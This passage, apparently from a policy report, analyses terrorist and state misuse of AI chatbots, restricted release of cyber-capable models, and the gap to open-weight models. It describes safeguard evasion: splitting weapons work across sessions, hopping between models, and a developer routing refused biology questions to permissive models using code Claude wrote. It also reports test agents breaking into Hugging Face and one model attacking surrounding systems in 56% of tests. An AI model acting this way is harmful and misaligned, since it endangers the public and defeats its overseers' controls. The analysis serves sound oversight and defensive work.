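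Juelich accepts in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the known cases have not reached the catastrophic level that AI safety experts fear. But she warns that small gains can add up to new abilities. She gives the example of drones, which former members said they learned to arm with important help from AI. Her study, as quoted by ASIS International, describes improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication that together enabled operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This description is hard to reconcile with the statement that she does not claim AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

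Small gains at each step of an attack do multiply. If an attack has five independent steps and AI makes success at each one 20% more likely, the chance of completing all five becomes about 2.5 times as high (1.2⁵). In a coordinated drone attack, the group can already manage every step some of the time, so these gains could allow a group that often fails to succeed often. They would not make up for missing materials. Klein thinks AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to produce, but says terrorists would still need nuclear material or biological agents, which are often hard to get.

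A stronger group might overcome that shortage indirectly, by winning more battles and so being able to capture laboratories, recruit scientists and work undisturbed for years. Islamic State made mustard gas while it held the Iraqi city of Mosul, which has a large university, but its chemical attacks killed few people. This route is slow, and governments can see a group seizing territory. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, so intent may be less of an obstacle than materials.

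A contagious pathogen is the most likely exception, because a small group would not need much material. The GAO did not test questions about pathogens, where companies put their strongest safeguards, so its results do not show that those safeguards would fail. There is some evidence that earlier safeguards failed. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes a February 2026 exercise in which Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, repeatedly got practical guidance on chemical, biological and similar weapons from frontier models.

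### Catching organised users

Checks on who opens an account are the easiest for an organised group to pass. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, told the GAO that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that the paid American accounts used in the test carry less risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true of most customers, but Boko Haram's units had paid subscriptions, software that hides a user's location, and helpers outside Nigeria. A company that relaxes its safeguards for paying customers in trusted countries could therefore apply weaker safeguards to a well-supported terrorist group than to someone with a free account.

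Monitoring is harder to satisfy, because the group has to reveal something of its purpose to get useful advice. Former members told Juelich that some of their accounts were blocked, so the companies probably caught part of this activity, but the units moved to other accounts. Closing an account therefore achieves little unless the company can find the others that belong to the same people. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can block related accounts and work with law enforcement (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Linking accounts would also let a company see the motorcycle question, which gives a monitor nothing to act on by itself, next to the questions about explosives.

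When one chatbot refused, the units tried another, so each company saw only some of their questions. This is the best argument for sharing warnings. Many technology companies already belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which keeps a shared database of *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, of known terrorist images and videos. A platform can use a hash to recognise a propaganda video that another platform has already removed. But Heath points out that the database tracks content, not the misuse of models. A new conversation about building a weapon would not match any hash in the database.

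Heath wants the forum, or something like it, to collect reports of terrorist misuse from AI companies and governments, check them and send warnings back. He notes that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk in its main safety framework. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, proposes a centre where company representatives and officials with security clearances could combine what they know. For example, a company may have records of suspicious conversations, an intelligence agency may know who the users are, and a researcher like Juelich may know how the group trains its members.

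Outsiders can also find warning signs that no company would see. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism got into an online forum where supporters of Islamic State exchanged advice on using AI and getting around its restrictions, according to Dnews' *Απλώς ρώτα το Grok*, a Greek report on Al Jazeera's coverage. If the researchers tell AI companies about a trick before it spreads, the companies can try to block it.

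Journalists, aid workers and students also ask about bombs and insurgents, and if companies share information about users, one company's wrongful flag may lead others to close an innocent person's accounts too. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing descriptions of methods widely but sharing names only when a human reviewer has found strong evidence.

Nobody has published good evidence of how well companies and governments cooperate now. In March, a member of Congress asked the GAO to examine how federal agencies work with technology firms to detect and disrupt extremists' use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). That review could provide evidence that the covert test did not.

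Any such system also has to include the least careful companies. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner. An exchange limited to American companies would have missed whatever Boko Haram asked DeepSeek. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports calls for the United States and China to act together. Even joint action would not reach a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because there is no account to close.

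## Weapons engineers using a commercial model: the Yemen missile cell

A group in northern Yemen had Anthropic's models write software for missiles, whereas Boko Haram's AI units mostly asked chatbots for advice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes the Yemen group, five other conventional-weapons cases and five biology cases. Anthropic's investigators could read many of the conversations, while Juelich had to rely on former fighters' memories.

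These cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are sold to the public. Many of the users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they got access through resellers or by hiding their location. The only case in the report involving the stronger Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy one.

### Copies of Claude as an engineering team

The Yemeni group, which Anthropic calls a cell, was working on three weapons at once: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles called R2000. One R2000 version was a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that few countries have built. It separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound.

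The members used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies and gave each a job, much as the head of a small engineering team would. One wrote the code that steers and steadies a missile, another did research, and a third checked the first one's work.

Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. Its members concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the whole project.

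They eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, though it says it saw only part of the programme. It closed the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built simulation tools that run on its own computers without Claude. It can keep testing ideas with them, but it would need another model or human programmers to do the rest of Claude's work.

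### Was it the Houthis?

Anthropic does not say who the cell worked for. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement at war with Yemen's recognised government, control much of the country's north. Some commentators treat the cell as theirs, including Akash Shah in *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an essay for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Mediafax's *Anthropic*, a Romanian news report, says only that the group may be the Houthis. That is a reasonable guess, since it would be hard to launch rockets in Houthi territory without the movement's permission, but the members could have been Houthi staff, contractors or foreign advisers.

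Other claims go well beyond the evidence. Shah writes that the group used AI to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles, but Anthropic reports only that the cell was trying to. The one flight Anthropic knows about is the failed rocket test. RMF24's *Atakowali w sandałach, dziś używają AI. Sztuczna inteligencja pomogła im stworzyć rakiety*, a Polish article based on the *Daily Mail*, repeats a claim that Claude taught the Houthis to build long-range missiles that correct their own course. It also mentions strikes on Riyadh's airport that killed 14 people, but says nobody knows whether Claude contributed to them.

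If the cell was Houthi, it belonged to a much larger force than the small terrorist group people usually imagine when they worry about AI and weapons. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) cites an estimate of 350,000 Houthi fighters and describes a smuggling network that brings in ballistic missiles and drone parts. In September 2024 the Houthis fired a missile about 2,000 km to central Israel and called it hypersonic. The cell's most ambitious projects therefore resemble weapons the Houthis already claimed to have, with Iranian help.

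### Freelancers, researchers and a purchasing manager

The other five conventional-weapons cases come from China and Russia. The descriptions of the users are Anthropic's assessments or the users' own claims.

| Project | Who was behind it | What Claude did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm, Russia | Probably freelancers with university ties | Wrote software to coordinate drones and choose targets | Simulation and tests on circuit boards |
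| Anti-torpedo system, China | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | Drafted a specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and some software | Documents and partial software |
| Jamming and attacking air defences, China | A defence researcher linked to military institutions | Built planning software | Twelve versions, no known use |
| Purchasing, Russia | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Found suppliers and drafted orders | At least one order described as shipped |
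| Intelligence on microwave weapons, China | A self-described defence writer leading a team of three | Gathered public information and drafted briefings | A 23-page report for officials |

The Russian freelancers designed their drones to pick targets, including people, and detonate without anyone's approval. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry, a claim Anthropic could not verify. Shah counts them, like the Yemeni cell, as non-state actors, but if the funding claim is true, they were closer to small military contractors.

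The Chinese users were more clearly connected to a state. The researcher working on air defences changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan partway through the project. The user with the anti-torpedo proposal sought the kind of criticism that Aum Shinrikyo had badly needed, telling Claude to criticise each draft as a hostile expert would and then revising it.

In the purchasing case, Claude helped with obtaining materials, a step that AI usually does little for. The manager wanted sensors and other equipment with both civilian and military uses, and Claude helped find intermediaries who could get European goods past export controls. Each request looked like routine office work, such as asking for a quotation, so a filter that judges one message at a time would have flagged little. The help was modest, since it is much easier to find a willing seller of sensors than of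 enriched uranium.

### Five biology cases without a stated weapon

None of the users in the biology cases said they wanted a weapon. Anthropic describes them as working scientists, does not claim they meant harm, and withholds the names of their institutions and countries. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* nevertheless reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

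The most detailed case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Virologists were seeking state funding for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause fever and severe pain for weeks or months. They planned *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, to study changes that affect how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. The application suggested that they were civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military institute.

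Such research could help people develop vaccines, or it could make the virus more dangerous. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the results into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. He found it concerning that a military institution was involved.

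Even the scientists may not know they are working on a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A company that read only such a researcher's conversations would find an honest description of apparently harmless work.

An innocent laboratory would produce the same conversations. Hiding one's location is also weak evidence of guilt, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide it to use Claude at all. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

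The other four cases are at least as hard to judge. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and probably had access to samples of the virus. The researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company thinks they helped mostly with clerical work. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block it.

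The last two researchers used Claude in work on venoms and toxins, which they presented largely as a search for medicines. The classifiers mostly allowed this too, because Anthropic designed them to stop beginners from making known weapons. One of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxin and viral proteins were involved. This is more suspicious than a false location, though scientists also have ordinary reasons to hide unpublished work.

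### When another model answers

Anthropic's investigators found that the chikungunya request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer knew refusals annoyed the scientists, so the platform used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The new version failed a test if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

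Anthropic concludes that its classifiers were robust in this case, and they did block the original request. But the chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit material from it that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Apparently the classifiers blocked the questions they detected, while Claude helped the same project with others.

A determined user whom Claude refuses can therefore turn to the next-best model that will answer, and loses only the difference in help between the two. Anthropic cannot tell from its records how good the competitor's answers were. It told the affected AI companies what it had found, and they may be able to check how good the answers were.

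Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) measures the difference for drone software. Models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Over nine levels of difficulty, Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20% of launches and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, in 1.6%. On an easier task, dropping a load within five metres of a stationary target, Opus 5 succeeded almost every time and Kimi K3 83% of the time. Someone who had to switch from Opus 5 to Kimi K3 would therefore lose much more on the harder task than on the easier one.

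Opus 5 also did better at steering than Mythos 5, which scored 10%, although Mythos is the more restricted model. A policy that restricts only the most advanced general model could therefore leave the best available model for programming weapons on open sale. These tests were simulations without real hardware, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the virologists' questions.

### What one company can see

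Nearly everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic, the company whose product the users misused. A second article in The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is especially fair for the biology cases, where outsiders do not know which countries to look at. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care about its image. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety, according to WDBO, an American broadcaster.

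Anthropic's report is fairly credible about what users asked and what Claude produced. Its judgements about who the users were and how much they gained deserve less confidence. The story of engineers replacing a team with Claude advertises Claude, but much of the report is embarrassing, including the missile software that safeguards failed to stop and the code that Claude wrote to help a reseller avoid Claude. A company inventing flattering stories would probably have left those out.

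Selection bias is a bigger problem here than honesty. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and does not say how many similar projects it looked for or missed. Users who hid their purpose well, or who used only another company's model, would not appear among them. The cases are therefore evidence that weapons engineers use commercial AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

Anthropic also cannot follow a project once it leaves the service. It writes that banning every linked account "shut down the whole operation" in the four weapons development cases, including the Yemeni cell's. That claim is too strong, because the cell kept its simulation tools and Anthropic could not see its workshop. Recovered missile parts would be better evidence, since software in a Houthi missile that matched code in Anthropic's records would show that Claude's work had reached a real weapon.

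### Help for people who can already build

Most beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial got stuck on practical work even with AI, but the weapons developers in Anthropic's report already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Several of the biologists had laboratories and state support. Many of these users also had protection, because the authorities where they worked were more likely to employ them than to arrest them.

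The same AI help therefore adds more to a skilled team's chance of building a weapon than to a beginner's. In an invented example, a weapon needs good software and three other independent steps, and AI raises the chance of getting the software right from 20% to 60%. A beginner with a 10% chance at each of the other steps goes from a 1 in 5,000 chance of success to about 1 in 1,700, while a skilled team with a 90% chance at each goes from about 15% to 44%. AI triples the chance of success for both, but the beginner remains very unlikely to succeed.

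A state with good programmers would start with a higher chance of success, and AI would mainly save it time. The failed rocket test suggests that much of this saving would come from diagnosing and correcting failures faster. If each attempt takes two months to build and two more to diagnose and correct, ten attempts take 40 months. If AI cuts the second part to two weeks, they take about 25. Even the best AI couldn't bring the total below 20 months unless the team also learned to build faster. A beginner rarely gets ten attempts, because failures cost money and draw police attention.

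None of this proves that the Yemeni cell gained so much from Claude, because Anthropic had no similar cell without Claude to compare it with. The members might otherwise have hired programmers, adapted free software themselves or asked Iran for help. Klein says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that the models of a year earlier would have been worse at improving missile or drone software. That makes it plausible that Claude gave the cell some advantage, but it doesn't show how much.

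Writing their own software could be valuable to the Houthis even if it were no better than Iran's. *Looking West*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, identifies missiles and drones as the movement's top priority, and funding and supplies independent of Iran as a key aim. AI can write the software, but it can't supply the parts, and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that Houthi weapons assembly depends on imported components at every level. Seizures of those components would delay a missile even if its software were perfect. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* draws on a database of more than 370 items captured in almost 140 seizures of Houthi-bound shipments.

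A better missile is also only a way to deliver a weapon, and the Houthis have no nuclear warhead to put on one. The biology cases are potentially more dangerous because a contagious virus can spread without a missile, but nobody in those cases has shown any intention to make a weapon.

Anthropic's approach to advanced biology is to combine filters with vetted access and keep enough records to notice misuse. Vetting should keep out most beginners, but it will be harder to apply to the virologists in these cases, who have real qualifications and laboratories and plausible medical reasons for their questions. A check on expertise alone would let them in, so a company would also have to decide which institutions and governments it trusts.

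## Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

It is more obvious whom to trust first in cybersecurity than in virology, because a company can start with the firms that wrote the software an attacker would target. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted the strongest abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September. Both are general-purpose models, and both companies limited access mainly because of what the models could do in a cyberattack.

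### Finding flaws and using them

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which announced the restricted release, claims that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mozilla said it used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's count is better evidence than Anthropic's because Mozilla was not selling the model.

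An attacker also has to move through a network after getting in. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

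A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement over the earlier Mythos is uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, which simulates industrial controls, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

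The institute gave the models a foothold inside both networks, which nobody was defending, and did not penalize them for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had also broken through the institute's defended network.

OpenAI rates cyber abilities on its own scale. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the top level, Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model that rating. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

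- It can find zero-days and build working exploits, at every level of severity, for many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra took control of a test computer through a well-protected browser, and in another test it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. While working on a set of known flaws, it also found and used two previously unknown ones (zero-days), which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. This is strong evidence for the first condition, though it comes from OpenAI's own tests.

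### What a cyberattack could do to a city

Past attacks on power, heating and hospitals give some idea of the scale.

| Attack | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Electricity in part of the city | About an hour |
| English hospitals, May 2017 | An estimated 19,000 appointments | About a week |
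| Lviv, January 2024 | Heating in more than 600 apartment buildings | Nearly two days |
| London hospitals, June 2024 | Many blood tests and more than 10,000 appointments | Months |

Investigators have linked very few deaths to these attacks. In London, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to one patient's death. Attacks on water systems have done even less harm. When intruders disabled a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, staff switched to manual operation. Ukrainian engineers likewise ended the 2015 blackout by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

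AI could make such attacks longer and more frequent. The 2015 attackers spent months inside the power companies' networks before switching anything off. A model that does days of expert work in hours could help a team prepare attacks on many utilities at once. Repair crews who can restore one substation in an afternoon might need weeks to restore a hundred, particularly if the attackers kept getting back in.

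After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some people in Puerto Rico waited nearly a year for electricity. Researchers estimated 2,975 excess deaths in a population of about 3.3 million, or roughly 1 in 1,100. At that rate, a city of one million would lose about 900 people, whereas the Hiroshima bomb killed at least a quarter of the people in the city. The hurricane itself caused some of the excess deaths, so the loss of power alone probably killed fewer people, though the death rate might be higher in a cold, crowded city.

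That would be a disaster, but it would not destroy the city. To make a city unliveable, attackers would probably have to break equipment that takes a year or more to replace, such as the largest transformers. This is possible in principle. In a 2007 test, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands. No attacker is publicly known to have done anything similar to a city's power grid.

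A cyberattack could come closer to being a city-scale weapon if it caused a toxic gas leak. In 2017 intruders got into the safety system meant to prevent explosions and leaks at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and accidentally shut the plant down. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which did not involve computers, killed thousands of people. But a cyberattack could kill on that scale only if a suitable plant stood close to a large population and the plant's mechanical safety devices also failed. So even a very capable cyber model could not destroy most cities.

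### Who got access

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Organisations seem to have qualified mainly because of the software they look after, since the announcement describes no checks on individual employees.

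The partners also faced fewer restrictions on how they used the model. An unofficial summary of the model's safety document, also titled *Project Glasswing*, says that classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. Defenders need this freedom because they often have to write an exploit to test whether a flaw is dangerous, but a dishonest employee of a partner could get the same help.

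Access widened in stages. WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but eventually wanted users to have models of its class. In June the company released Mythos 5 and a public version of it, Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute. Their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been on general sale since 1 September and declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. Mythos 5.1 answers more of these requests, but only for vetted organisations. In September all of those organisations were in the United States. London's hospitals, for example, could benefit from American companies' repairs to shared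 software but could not use the model to examine their own systems.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. It planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. The public version should refuse to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected systems or to carry out complete attacks on those systems. It refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

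When OpenAI tried to get past Astra's refusals with jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI also runs classifiers and reviews suspicious accounts, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. Those safeguards became more important in November, when OpenAI began selling its newer models to the public.

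### The Discord group

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group collected information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group's method was fairly simple. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew about partly from information hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

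Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says there was no evidence that this affected the company's core systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group could query the model, but nobody has reported that the group obtained the model weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

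David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said the breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. With that many people, even a small risk per person adds up. If 5,000 people had access and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 39%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the evidence falls far short of showing that. A contractor's login would have made it easier for the Discord group to get in, and a foreign spy with no such contact would not have that advantage.

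### What insiders learn first

A company uses a new model internally before giving its first partners access. During that time, its staff can learn of serious flaws in widely used programs. If the model finds a thousand zero-days, the company holds a list that any intelligence agency would want. It can report the flaws to the software's makers, but until the makers fix them, an employee could sell or misuse the information without stealing the model.

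Internal testing can also harm outsiders by accident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened its controls. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the measures for Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. OpenAI then tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

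The American government often learns about a model before the public does. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and that officials can test models on classified systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept working with Anthropic after the Pentagon broke with the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. If it finds a zero-day while testing a model, it may prefer to keep the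 flaw for spying rather than have it fixed.

Rivals can also learn a lot about a restricted model. Journalists at *Fortune* learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details in a publicly accessible database. Google, which makes competing models, was a launch partner, so some of its engineers could try Mythos Preview while the public could not. Even without seeing how a model works, a competitor benefits from knowing that an ability is possible, as the Livermore physicists did when they designed their bomb.

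### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the government a formal role in this early period. Officials develop a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

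Officials have a reason to keep the test secret, since a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But they kept most of the other rules secret as well. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published it.

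Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the framework would limit and log employees' access to a model during the review. It also reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, so the review may miss months of earlier internal use. The framework excludes open-weight models and does not bind Chinese developers.

Events in June also cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, says the government vetted these partners, while OpenAI says only that it had told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American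 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly refuse. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but if the company expected export controls for refusing, it had little choice.

### Should defenders go first?

Software makers can fix a flaw for everyone, so giving them the best tool a month before anyone else can prevent attacks worldwide. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction because the software industry needed time to prepare. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models are only months behind, so that time is limited.

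How much defenders can do in that time depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose defenders have five months, and each month half of the unrepaired copies of a browser get the repair. By the end, about 97% of copies are repaired. If it takes two years to repair half the machines in a water plant, only about 13% are repaired after five months. Published repairs can also help attackers work out what the flaw was. A head start therefore protects browsers much better than it protects the old equipment that keeps a city running.

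Sceptics doubt that the danger justified a restricted release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But the public GPT-5.5 had safeguards, which may have prevented one. This suggests that a company can sometimes restrict dangerous answers without withholding the whole model.

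The people who choose the first users gain power over everyone else. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses before a small bank could, and a developer the government dislikes might wait longer for approval than its competitors. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access before an election. Neither group has shown that officials chose partners for political reasons, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect.

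A review could also make people too confident. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gold that the government's testers lack the staff and computing power of the companies they examine. Customers who hear that a model has passed a classified test cannot know whether the test had the model attack a defended hospital or only an undefended network. Passing a review also doesn't stop a contractor from gaining access to a model by guessing a web address.

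There is a strong case for giving defenders a head start when software updates quickly. Most of these objections are about who chooses the defenders and how secretly, and some have fairly simple remedies. The June order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which would spread the benefit beyond large companies. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough threshold, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and to let companies challenge restrictions in court. The government could also publish the list of trusted partners. This might help intruders pick a contractor to target, but Anthropic accepted that risk when it named its launch partners on the first day.

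## Open, copied and stolen models

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until someone can get the same ability without restrictions. That can happen if another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, a rival copies the restricted model by training on its outputs (distillation), or someone steals its weights.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, fix weak safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. It loses these options once it publishes the model's weights, because people can copy and share them and run the model on computers the company can't monitor. They can also remove the safeguards the company trained into the model. The company may publish a safer version later, but people can keep using the old one.

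Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. (CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.)

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap in scores was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

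Public tests may make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. With that correction, Epoch's estimate of four months would become nearly eight. The analysis also says that private tests could overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy would perform worse.

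At hacking, leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In the 32-step simulated network that AISI also used to test Mythos Preview, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than a weaker closed model released seven months earlier.

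### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched it between August and November. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, was the first open model with a serious chance of matching it.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete takeovers of the network | Exploits giving full control, of 41 flaws |
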